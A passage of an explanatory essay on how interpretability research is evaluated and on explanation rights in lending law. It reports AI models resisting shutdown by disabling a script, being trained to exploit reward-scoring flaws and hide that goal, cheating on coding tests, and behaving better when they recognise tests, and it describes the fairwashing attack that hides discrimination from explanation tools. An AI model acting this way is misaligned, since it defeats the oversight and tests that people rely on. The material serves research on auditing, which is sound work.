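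Google DeepMind also advises researchers to start with the method that takes the least effort, even if it doesn't examine the model's internals. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The team read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that the cause was confusion about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, the model always complied, so they did not investigate further.

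A proxy task can also test understanding, for instance by having researchers predict the effect of an intervention. Neel Nanda, a member of the team, says in his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that objective tasks protect researchers from fooling themselves. He adds that the task must also be a decent proxy for something that matters, because a true insight can still be useless.

### Actionability

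In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) propose a criterion that extends beyond safety. They call interpretability research actionable if its insights guide actions outside interpretability that people would not have taken otherwise. They grade it on concreteness, which is how precisely the research specifies an action, and validation, which is how much evidence there is that the action works.

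Suppose a researcher finds the lender's income rule. The proposal "This could inform work on fairness" is neither concrete nor validated. The proposal "Ask applicants who declare just under 30,000 whether they have left out any overtime pay" is concrete, but it isn't validated until the lender tries it and counts how many refusals become acceptances. A proposal has to be concrete before it can be validated, because an action can't be tested until someone specifies it.

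Orgad and colleagues place early circuit research low on both dimensions, though they consider it essential groundwork. Some methods for editing facts stored in a model score high on both, as does a project that extracted new chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters.

They complain that the field grades "on a curve" by comparing interpretability methods only with one another. They argue that a method for changing a model should beat prompting and fine-tuning, work in more than one setting and leave unrelated abilities intact. A method meant for users should improve their decisions. They also keep faithfulness as a criterion, so they are adding usefulness to the earlier tests.

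### Steering a model and detecting a concept

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) makes the kind of comparison that Orgad and colleagues ask for. Its 500 concepts come from the published labels of SAE features in two Gemma 2 models, and a language model wrote examples with and without each concept. In the detection task, a method must identify which texts contain the concept. Methods are scored by the area under the ROC curve, on which guessing would get 0.5.

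In the steering task, a method must make the model include a given concept in its answer to an unrelated instruction. A language model rates the answer 0, 1 or 2 on each of three criteria, which are whether it includes the concept, whether it follows the instruction and how fluent it is. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 3/(1/2 + 1/2 + 1/1) = 1.5. A single 0 makes the whole score 0, so a method can't score well by making the model mention the concept in an answer that is incoherent or ignores the instruction.

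| Method | Detection (0 to 1) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning a small add-on to the weights) | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |

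Difference in means subtracts the average activity on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. ReFT-r1, a new method by Wu and colleagues, learns one direction for both tasks.

The SAEs did poorly at both tasks, but it matters more for a standard that the ranking of methods changed so much between them. The linear probe was among the best methods for detection but among the worst for steering. Choosing SAE features with labelled examples greatly improved detection but slightly worsened steering. Counting words, which ignores the model's activity, detected concepts almost as well as the SAE features chosen with labelled examples, so a high detection score on these texts is weak evidence that a method has found anything inside the model.

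Wu and colleagues acknowledge that poor labels are partly to blame for the SAE scores. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) followed this up in *Steering LLMs?* with posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums where users tag posts by topic. They looked for SAE features that are active on posts with a given tag, such as "baseball", and kept the 50 best matches from each forum. When they steered with these features and tuned the strength for each, the scores were close to the LoRA figure from AxBench, though still below prompting.

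This shows that bad labels had hidden some of what SAEs can do, but not that SAEs match LoRA, because Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA figure from Wu and colleagues, who had measured it on other concepts. The new labels were also easier, since prompting scored higher with them too. Jørgensen and Hansen also chose which concepts to test by keeping the SAE's best matches, while a developer usually needs a method that works for a particular concept.

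### Searching for a hidden behaviour

Auditing games come closer to the work that safety researchers want interpretability to do. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit flaws in the scoring used to train such models, and to conceal this objective. Four teams that did not know the objective then investigated the model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four identified the objective.

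Google DeepMind praises the game as a proxy task for testing understanding but doubts that its result would carry over to real cases. The investigators received a dataset that included some of the suspicious documents used to train the model, so some solutions amounted to a sophisticated text search. If a text search would also have found the objective, a team's success is weaker evidence for any interpretability tool it used. Four teams are also too few to compare tools, and researchers can't rerun the game with people who have learned the answer.

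Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent and the single model with 56. They planted each of 14 behaviours in four copies of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. The behaviours included flattery, invented citations and a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. Each copy learned its behaviour from either example conversations or documents describing it, and was then trained not to confess by one of two methods, the tougher of which also penalised confessions.

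The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model under investigation, and in 12 of the 13 set-ups it had one extra tool. After a fixed amount of work it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if a language model judged that any of them described the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times for each model and set-up.

| Extra tool | Success rate over all models |
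|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to the model's internals. In text completion, the model continues a passage outside the usual chat format. In prefilling, the agent writes the first words of the model's answer. A second language model, the helper, writes many varied prompts and collects the replies. Without the helper, the techniques did not help the agent, partly because it often failed to use them. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion without the helper, the agent never tried it.

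The five tools that use internal activity raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models trained on documents, but lowered it by about 3.5 to 4 points on the models with the tougher training against confession. SAEs and the logit lens gave little benefit on any type of model. On the hardest type, which learned from conversations and had the tougher training, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 points.

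One exception was a model that expressed scepticism whenever users discussed specific AI legislation. The agent discovered this in only 1 of 16 runs by chatting, but in 8 when it used SAE features related to AI governance to guide its questions. Prefilling with a helper succeeded in 15 runs. This test is less independent than the others because the model was one of the 12 on which Sheshadri and colleagues had developed their tools.

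In another case, the model had a hidden habit of cheating on impossible programming tasks by writing code that only passed the tests. The SAE revealed features for the input and output formats of programming problems, which pointed towards this habit, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed it. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a "tool-to-agent gap", meaning that a tool can produce good evidence without helping the agent that uses it. A low score in AuditBench may therefore be due to the tool, the way its output is presented or the agent, and the tools might rank differently with a more capable agent.

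As in *Pando*, the researchers had planted everything there was to find. They concede that narrow training of this kind may leave clearer traces than a behaviour that emerges gradually. Text completion also suits models trained on documents, because a model trained on thousands of descriptions of its own behaviour may well generate another. Text completion succeeded in 86.6% of runs on the easier of those models.

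### When the proxy stops tracking the goal

A familiar objection to proxy tasks is Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it. Google DeepMind also raises this objection, with the example of a lie detector that only catches a model when its reasoning includes an admission such as "I should lie now". If 95 of the 100 lies in a benchmark come with such an admission, the detector scores 95%. If a more careful model admits only 5 of its 100 lies, the detector catches 5%, and improving its benchmark score from 80% to 95% has not made it useful for catching that model's lies.

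SAE research is arguably a real example. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* and *SAEBench* both suggest that better reconstruction may not mean better results on the tasks people care about. AuditBench may be another example. Sheshadri and colleagues refined their tools only on models with the milder training against confession, and the internal tools stopped helping on the tougher models. They may have fitted the tools too closely to the development models, or the other models may simply be harder to audit.

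Google DeepMind recommends that researchers keep trying to break their own proxy, test it on different data and replace it when it stops tracking the goal. This is sensible advice for a research team but hard to apply to a standard. Changing the test is the best protection against Goodhart's law, but people who want to compare this year's tools with last year's need it to stay the same. A standards body could keep part of the test private and publish a new version at intervals, running the old and new versions side by side once so that readers can relate the two sets of scores. The test would also need to include models trained in several ways, as Sheshadri and colleagues recommend, because nobody knows which training method produces models most like a future one that is hiding something.

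### Tools that work for unknown reasons

Some critics object that a usefulness test rewards tools that nobody understands. The blog post *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that pragmatic researchers take on all the extra work of interpretability and then compete with black-box methods that avoid it. The tools that survive are the ones that beat those methods, whether or not they produced understanding. The post criticises tools that describe a model's internal activity in words, because users can't trace which activity led to a description, and the description may include thoughts the model never had. It advises researchers to commit either to understanding the model or to improving the metric.

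Not knowing what a tool responds to matters less when people can check its output in some other way. Smith and colleagues don't know what their linear probe responds to. It may be a single concept of harmful intent or a mixture of many others. But they can label new prompts by hand and count the probe's mistakes, so a developer could reasonably use it on similar prompts, though with less confidence on a completely new kind of jailbreak.

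The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 is different because there is no independent measure of how often the model would misbehave if it didn't suspect a test. The 8% is meaningful only if the steering vector removed the suspicion and did nothing else. If the vector also contained something related to misbehaviour, it may have caused some of the misbehaviour the researchers counted. Google DeepMind doubts that this happened but says researchers must check for it, which is a test of faithfulness. So when nobody can observe the right answer directly, a tool's usefulness depends on knowing why it works.

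### Curiosity and the field's record

Bau (2025), in *In Defense of Curiosity*, uses the history of Venetian glass to respond to Google DeepMind. By 1600, Venetian glassmakers were producing spectacle lenses, which had enormous practical value. In 1609, Galileo ground lenses for a telescope and showed the Venetian Senate ships hours before they were visible to the naked eye. The senators doubled his salary. He then pointed the telescope at the sky, where there was nothing of practical interest, and found the moons of Jupiter. Bau thinks that AI offers a similar opportunity to learn what thinking is, and that researchers should take it even if they can't name a use for the answer.

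The story is persuasive about where discoveries come from, but it is a poor guide to how many researchers should work this way, because we tend to remember the curious people who found something. Galileo's telescope had also passed a practical test. People could check what it showed them when the ships arrived, so they had a reason to trust it before anyone used it on objects that nobody could visit. Researchers might come to trust an interpretability method in the same way, by testing it on tasks with checkable answers before using it to study what a model believes.

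Google DeepMind accepts that undirected research may produce the most important insights and that part of the field should pursue it. But it argues that the next researcher to choose a project should probably be more pragmatic, because curiosity-driven work already attracts more people than its value justifies. It suggests exploring freely for a fixed period, often two weeks, then looking for a task on which the insight makes a difference. The team finds it hard to tell whether ambitious reverse-engineering is overcrowded. A two-week limit would also exclude some ideas that take longer to prove right, and no benchmark measures that loss.

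Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, argues that the field's practical record is better than its reputation. In 2013, two researchers used a new attribution method to find an image classifier that beat the existing ones. The later discovery of induction heads, attention heads that continue a pattern from earlier in a text, led to better designs for state space models, an alternative to transformers. Orgad and colleagues credit the same discovery with influencing the design of Mamba, a prominent state space model. A benchmark for steering or auditing would not have measured this discovery's value, which supports Bau's argument.

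Potts also counts informal analysis of how networks learn and behave as interpretability, and says that all major innovations come from such analysis. The claim is hard to dispute under a definition that broad, but it provides little evidence about SAEs or circuits in particular.

Potts is much less positive about safety, where he could not point to a success story in August 2025. When an update made the chatbot model GPT-4o extremely flattering, people noticed the problem from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody used a circuit or an internal warning sign. If his own livelihood depended on assessing a model's risks, Potts would rely on large-scale adversarial testing for now and invest in interpretability for when such testing starts to fail. The later audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 fits fairly well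 as a case of such testing failing. The behavioural tests had stopped working because the model recognised them, and an internal method partly restored them.

### A standard for each task

A usefulness test compares methods at a particular job, and their ranking can reverse when the job changes. In AuditBench, the agent with Petri's summaries succeeded in 41 of 64 runs at finding the habit of deferring to users who are wrong, compared with 17 for the agent that only chatted. For the model that withholds information to protect animals, the figures were 37 and 60. The totals were 78 and 77, so the agents would be nearly tied in a combined ranking. An auditor who suspects one of these behaviours should still clearly prefer the agent that found it more often.

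Averaging more tasks doesn't solve this, because someone has to decide how much each task counts. In AxBench, the linear probe beats prompting if only detection counts, but loses badly if steering has much weight. A company that wants to monitor millions of conversations cheaply would reasonably choose different weights from one that wants to change its model's tone.

A standard could define each task separately. For an audit, it would specify the kinds of model, the access investigators have, how long they may work, who or what uses the tool, and how many guesses they may make. Ten guesses is a generous limit if a false accusation would do serious harm. The standard would also require a comparison with the best black-box method, with equal effort put into making that method usable. This effort matters because a helper model turned text completion from a useless tool into the most successful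 one. For steering, the standard would require scores for both the target concept and unrelated abilities. A developer could then claim that a tool meets the standard for detecting harmful requests without implying that it is good at finding hidden objectives.

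## Accountability: what people affected by a decision need from an explanation

Usefulness tests mostly set tasks that matter to developers and auditors. Someone whose loan application a model has just refused has a different task, which is to find out whether the refusal was a mistake and, if so, to get it reversed. This is the concern of accountability, and it leads to an argument against relying on test scores alone:

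1. A decision-maker is accountable for a decision only if someone else can check it, contest it and have it corrected.
2. To do that, people need the true reason for this particular decision, in a form that the affected person can use and an outsider can verify.
3. A good average score for an explanation method provides none of these things.
4. So a good average score does not make a decision-maker accountable.

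The third premise is the easiest to defend. Suppose a lender refuses 10,000 people a year and uses a method that correctly identifies the main reason 97% of the time. Then 300 people receive a false reason, in letters that look like the other 9,700. The 97% accuracy rate helps a regulator choose between methods and gives each applicant some grounds for believing the letter, but it doesn't help any of the 300 discover that their letter is wrong.

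The second premise is too strong. An official can sometimes correct a decision by looking at the case afresh, without anyone learning why the model made it. Even then, the applicant has to know what evidence to send. Payslips will help if the reason for the rejection was a low income, but not if it was an unpaid debt. Without the true reason, people often have to guess what to contest.

### A ten-euro phone contract

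Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. There are exceptions, for example where a contract requires such a decision, but the organisation must then let people ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

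Scholars disagreed for years about whether this amounts to a right to an explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that it does in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about a phone contract costing €10 a month. A mobile operator had refused a customer, CK, the contract because an automated assessment by the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and gave her a score that suggested very good credit standing. Its explanation therefore failed even the weakest predictive test, because it implied the wrong outcome for the one case it was supposed to explain.

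An expert appointed by the Austrian court wanted the company to disclose CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the six months before and after hers, so that CK could verify this information.

The CJEU, by contrast, held that people can require an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough, because most people could not understand it. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have changed the result.

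"Actually applied" requires the explanation to be faithful, and "intelligible" rules out a printout of every weight. The Court set no measure for either requirement and did not say how much accuracy a company may give up to make an explanation shorter. For example, a letter that mentions only three of a model's 200 inputs is short but incomplete.

The Austrian court had also asked whether the information must be extensive enough for the person to check that it is accurate, but the Court's answer contains no such requirement. If a company thinks that the information includes trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed material to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. National law can't automatically exclude access because a trade secret is at stake. The authority or court can therefore see what the company wants to withhold, but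 the ruling gives no method for checking that the company's account of its model is true.

The right also depends on who made the decision. In an earlier case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the Court held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a note by the law firm Arthur Cox, explains that this applies where another company "draws strongly" on the score. Without this rule, a credit agency could say that it only supplied a number, and the phone operator could say that it knew nothing about the calculation.

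### Two duties under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classifies as high-risk, including most systems for assessing people's creditworthiness. Article 13 requires providers to make these systems transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret their output. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. Where applicable, they must also describe what the system can do to explain its output, but they need not state how accurate those explanations are.

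Article 86 entitles the person affected to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers most of the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as credit, recruitment and education, but applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. Article 86 sets no measure of faithfulness either. A lender could perhaps describe the system's role as "it calculates a risk score that our staff consider", which might be true without helping the applicant contest the decision.

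A 2026 amendment known as the AI Omnibus (published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database) postponed the main rules for high-risk systems, including Article 13, partly because technical standards were late. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Article 86 is in a different part of the Act, and the Omnibus leaves it unchanged. Under the amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, everything not listed separately, including Article 86, applies from 2 August 2026. Formally, then, people already have the right. But the provisions that classify systems as high-risk are postponed to December 2027, so a lender could argue that no system yet counts as high-risk. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III. A court may have to decide between these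 readings.

Under the amended Article 111, the Act covers high-risk systems on the market before the new date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A private lender that introduces a credit model in November 2027 and leaves its design alone could therefore avoid the Act's duties indefinitely, although the GDPR would still apply. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

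### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

US lenders have had to give reasons for much longer. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rules, Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit must state the specific principal reasons. It can't just say that the applicant failed to reach the required score. The official commentary on Regulation B adds that the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered or scored.

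The commentary does not prescribe one way of selecting the principal reasons. A lender may look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below people who only just passed, or below all applicants. The two comparisons can give different answers, as in this invented example:

| | Points for income | Points for credit history |
|---|---|---|
| This applicant | 10 | 12 |
| Average of those who only just passed | 14 | 20 |
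| Average of all applicants | 20 | 15 |

The applicant is 4 points below the average for those who only just passed on income and 8 points below it on credit history, so credit history is the main reason for the rejection. If the comparison is with the average for all applicants, the shortfalls are 10 and 3, and income is the main reason. A lender with two factors would probably mention both. With 30 factors and room for about four reasons, the choice of comparison can determine which reasons the applicant is given. Attribution methods based on Shapley values involve a similar choice, because they also measure a person against some average.

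The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, applied these rules to machine learning in 2022, confirming that lenders must give specific reasons even if they use complex algorithms (CFPB, 2022). A footnote in the accompanying guidance came closest to a test of faithfulness. In it, the Bureau warned that methods which explain a model after the fact only approximate it, and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation, but it did not specify how close the approximation had to be.

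The bureau withdrew that guidance, CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), on 12 May 2025. Lenders still have to give specific and accurate reasons, because the withdrawal did not repeal the Act or Regulation B. But they no longer have the regulator's guidance that a model's complexity does not excuse them from doing so, or its warning about approximations.

| Rule | What it requires | Measure of faithfulness | Status in October 2026 |
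|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | The procedure and principles actually applied, in intelligible form | None | In force |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Enough transparency for organisations to interpret a system's output | None for explanations, though providers must state the system's accuracy | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | None | In force on paper, but its scope before December 2027 is disputable |
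| US Regulation B | The specific principal reasons, drawn from factors actually scored | None, and several selection methods are acceptable | In force, but the 2022 guidance is withdrawn |

### The case for accuracy without explanation

Some philosophers and doctors think demanding explanations is a mistake, at least in medicine. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still don't fully understand why lithium stabilises mood. Medicine's explanations have often been wrong, while a well-run trial can show that a treatment works even if nobody knows why. London therefore thinks proven accuracy can matter more than an explanation. He wants hospitals to use each AI system only for the tasks on which researchers have validated it.

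In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam doubt that existing methods can explain a decision about an individual patient. A heat map may show which part of a chest X-ray influenced a model, but not which features there mattered. A doctor who sees a highlighted patch of lung is likely to assume that the model relied on the same features a doctor would. Ghassemi and colleagues recommend thorough validation instead, including tests on patients from other hospitals, and advise against making explanations a condition of clinical use. They still see a role for explanation methods in developing and auditing models.

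Their argument is strong when the patient and the hospital want the same thing. Suppose an unexplained model diagnoses 970 of 1,000 patients correctly and a more readable one diagnoses 950. The readable model misdiagnoses 20 more patients, and most people about to be tested would want the more accurate one. A lender and an applicant want the same thing less often, since a lender can make more money by refusing some people who would have repaid.

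Accuracy is also harder to prove in lending than in medicine, because a lender only learns whether the people it accepted repay, while a hospital can follow up both the patients a model flagged and those it cleared. If a lender accepts 60 of 100 applicants and 59 repay, it can report that 98% of its acceptances were correct, even if all 40 people it refused would also have repaid.

### The case for readable models

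In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin recommends models that people can read directly over accurate black boxes with doubtful explanations. She argues that an explanation that matched a black box perfectly could replace the black box. One that matches only 90% of the time is wrong about one decision in ten, so nobody can rely on it for a particular case.

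Her best-known example compares COMPAS, a commercial tool that some US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, with a short list of rules learned from data. The list predicts another arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. It is about as accurate as COMPAS, which has a secret formula and can use more than a hundred inputs. A male defendant aged 18 to 20 can see that the list uses his sex to predict his arrest, and can object to that in court.

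Rudin's claim is most convincing for data like this, where each column already means something to people. Photographs and text are harder because a pixel or a letter means little by itself. Readable designs exist for images too, but people can misread them. For example, Rudin helped design ProtoPNet, the classifier that often matched patches with no bird part in common.

### One person wronged by an accurate model

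Suppose an independent study followed up all of a lender's applicants, including those its model refused, and found that the model was right about 98% of them. The model refused one woman because her credit file contained the bankruptcy of another person with the same name.

Validation won't help her, because the model is working as intended and her case is one of the expected 2%. London's argument may justify using the model, but it gives her no way to find the mistake. However, London and Ghassemi and colleagues were writing about medicine, and they did not claim that accuracy removes the need for appeals.

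A readable model would help her. If one of its rules is "refuse anyone with a bankruptcy in the past seven years", she can see which entry to dispute. She can also apply the rule to her corrected file to check whether the lender should now accept her.

The lender could achieve almost as much with a black box, though, if it told her that the model would have accepted her without the bankruptcy. The CJEU suggested that this sort of explanation might be sufficient. It covers only her case, but it identifies the entry that mattered. She can't check it without running the model, so she has to trust the lender or find someone with access. A readable model mainly helps here by letting her verify the reason on her own.

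Now suppose that her file is correct, but her income was low last year because she was on parental leave. A readable model or a good explanation of a black box would give her the true reason for the refusal, but the refusal would stand unless somebody at the lender could consider what the model left out. This is why Article 22 of the GDPR provides for human intervention and a right to contest the decision, and why even a perfect standard for explanations would meet only part of the accountability argument's first premise.

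### When the lender chooses the explanation

Anyone who contests a decision usually gets the explanation from the organisation they are contesting it with. That organisation may prefer an explanation that hides discrimination or discourages an appeal. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, published in 2020, Slack and colleagues showed how it could do this even if an outsider runs a respected explanation method. SHAP is a widely used way of computing Shapley values. The attack, which Rawal and colleagues later recreated for their fairwashing test, works as follows:

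1. Build a model that discriminates, for example by deciding entirely on race.
2. Generate the kind of altered inputs that LIME or SHAP would use, and train a detector to distinguish them from real cases.
3. Build a second, harmless model that uses only an irrelevant feature.
4. Combine them so that real cases go to the discriminating model, and inputs that look artificial go to the harmless one.

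LIME and SHAP explain a model mainly from its outputs on altered inputs. If a model discriminates against real applicants but behaves harmlessly on altered inputs, the explanations mostly describe the harmless behaviour. Slack and colleagues built such models with data on criminal defendants, US communities and German borrowers. In many cases, race or gender no longer ranked as the most important feature in the explanations, although the models used nothing else to decide about real people.

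An auditor with the lender's records could still catch this attack by comparing real decisions across groups, or by tracing which of the two models handled a case, but a single applicant has neither the records nor the code. The attack is also deliberate fraud, and would be hard to carry out for a lender that has documented its model honestly for a regulator.

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt et al., 2022) describes how a company can try several explanations of a decision and send the one it likes best, even if it hasn't rigged the model. Methods that explain a model after the fact require many choices, such as the algorithm, its settings and the average person used for comparison. These choices can change the explanation, and there is usually no known correct answer that would prove any of them wrong.

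Suppose a model relies partly on ethnicity, and each of six explanation methods has a 30% chance of leaving ethnicity out of an applicant's top four reasons. If those chances were independent, at least one method would leave it out in about 88% of cases (1 − 0.7⁶), and whoever chooses the explanation could use that one. Real methods share techniques, so their omissions would overlap and the true figure would be lower. Krishna and colleagues interviewed data scientists and found that running several methods is already common.

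A company can mislead people even with a true explanation. Suppose a different lender refuses only applicants who both earn under 30,000 and live in the North. It could tell a northerner who earns 28,000 that it would have accepted her with an income of 30,000, without mentioning that it would also have accepted her at 28,000 if she had lived elsewhere. Running the model again with a different income would confirm the lender's statement. To find the omission, someone has to test features that the lender didn't mention.

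Bordt and colleagues conclude that these methods can't achieve the purpose of transparency laws when the two sides have opposing interests. They add that an examiner with enough access to check an explanation could examine the model directly, which makes the explanation unnecessary. That is a good reason for an auditor not to rely on the company's explanations, but it applies less to the applicant, who can't examine the model and still needs to know what to contest. An auditor could check a sample of the letters to give applicants a reason to believe the rest.

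Such checks would need rules requiring the company to commit to an explanation method before it makes any decisions, preferably with a regulator's approval, since it could otherwise pick whichever method suits it overall. The company would also have to keep each applicant's data and the version of the model that decided the case. An examiner could then change the factors cited as decisive in the letter and see whether the decision changes. The examiner should also vary some features omitted from the letter, especially those protected by discrimination law. This second test would have exposed the lender that mentioned only income, and it doesn't require general agreement on how to measure faithfulness.

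### What an auditor could verify in a system card

The developers of the most capable AI models also choose how to explain their own products. They publish new models' test results in reports called system cards, which can include evidence from inside the model. In Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, misbehaviour rose from 0% to about 8% when researchers subtracted the internal direction associated with recognising tests. If a system card for a 2026 model made a similar claim, an outsider's ability to confirm it would depend on the access the developer gave them.

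| Claim | Access an auditor needs | What the auditor would still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| The model never misbehaved in the ordinary tests | The prompts, the scoring rules and black-box access (inputs and outputs only) | That this is the version the developer released |
| It misbehaved in 8% of tests after the subtraction | The direction, and a way of subtracting it | If the developer operates the tool, that it makes the stated change |
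| The subtraction removed test recognition and nothing else | White-box access (internal activity and weights), and time for new experiments | That no untested side effect explains the result |

The auditor would also need to know how many tests were run. If the model misbehaved in none of 100 tests, its true rate of misbehaviour could still be as high as about 3%. If it misbehaved in eight of them, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3.5% to 15%.

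The third claim is the most important for safety, because the 8% means little without it. An auditor could subtract random directions of the same size and check whether misbehaviour also rises. They could also check whether the real subtraction makes the model worse at unrelated tasks. They would want a list of the other directions the developer tried, since a developer that searched through thousands could report only the one with the most reassuring result.

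Outside evaluators rarely have the time for such work. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, they often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a model's release, and system cards can give little detail about how the developer obtained its results. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' knowledge of biology, agreed on five business days to test OpenAI's Astra model but received four, spread over six calendar days. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

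Biology tests mostly need a model's answers, while null baselines for interpretability can need much more computation and access. At the speed Korznikov and colleagues reported, 20 null SAEs for one layer of a small model would take one processor ten days. An auditor with more processors could finish sooner, but a frontier model would need larger SAEs, and its developer would first have to share the model's internal activity.

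NPR reports that Anthropic has arranged for evaluators from Accenture, a consulting firm, to work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. If that includes the model's weights and permission to run new experiments, it could be enough to check all three claims in the table. But Accenture also promotes Anthropic's AI tools to companies as a business partner, so it may be reluctant to report that Anthropic's evidence is weak, just as a lender may be reluctant to tell an applicant that her address counted against her. No law yet requires AI companies to admit outside evaluators, so developers can largely decide who examines their evidence and for how long.

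## Consensus among researchers and formal standards

An outside evaluator with full access to a model would still have to choose a test and decide what result is good enough. Researchers and standards bodies have published a good deal of guidance on this, and they broadly agree on a few distinctions, such as the one between a faithful explanation and a convincing one. They share some software and benchmarks but no default procedure, and nobody has set a generally accepted pass mark.

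### How many neurons are readable?

Researchers can disagree even about what counts as "readable". Many neurons, called polysemantic, respond to things that seem unrelated. The leading explanation has been superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same neuron because they rarely occur together. If that is right, researchers have to separate the concepts before they can study them, which is what SAEs are for. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its main evidence and could study most neurons directly. Cammarata, who works at the AI company Goodfire and had helped to make the case for superposition, calls the essay a working hypothesis.

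His best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects pointed, V-like shapes. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, it also responds to pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, an aggregator's summary, reports that he revised the essay on 30 October to make clear that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which share the V shape. Both descriptions are true, but the V shape is the better one because it also covers the pool tables.

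The figures that drew most attention appear in IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. It reports that about 2% of neurons were judged readable in Cammarata's 2023 project at OpenAI, while in his preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a large open model, the share with one main function was near 90%. The two figures come from different models and tools, and they count different units by different criteria.

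The 2% figure comes from the test of how well GPT-4's descriptions predict the activity of neurons in GPT-2 XL, and it depends on the cut-off used. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that the descriptions captured more than half the variance for 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons, or 1.7%. That cut-off corresponds to a correlation of about 0.71, and at a correlation of 0.8 only about 0.3% of the neurons would have passed.

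The 90% figure comes from a judgement about "neuron poles". A neuron in Qwen3-32B can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and Cammarata counts each sign as a separate pole. According to the extracts from the essay that the blogger thezvi quotes in *I Can See Everything*, roughly 90% of poles have one main function, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related functions, and Cammarata's team does not yet understand the remaining 2–4%.

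Counting poles instead of neurons can by itself raise the share that passes. Suppose a researcher audits 100 neurons, and 20 of their 200 poles fail, each in a different neuron. Then 90% of poles pass, but only 80% of neurons have two passing poles. Some of those 80 neurons may still have a different function at each pole.

Cammarata also went back to GPT-2 XL. Hindustan Times reports that he now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons. The margin of error is about four points, so chance does not explain the change from 1.7%. The two headline figures differ by 88 points, and about 68 of those points remain when the model is the same.

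An older criterion gave intermediate results. *Anthropic's SoLU Softmax Linear Unit* summarises work on a network component that Anthropic designed to make neurons easier to interpret. In that work, a neuron met this criterion if a person could quickly find a clear hypothesis for its activity.

| What counts as readable | Model | Share that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions from a description correlate at 0.8 or more with real activity | GPT-2 XL | about 0.3% |
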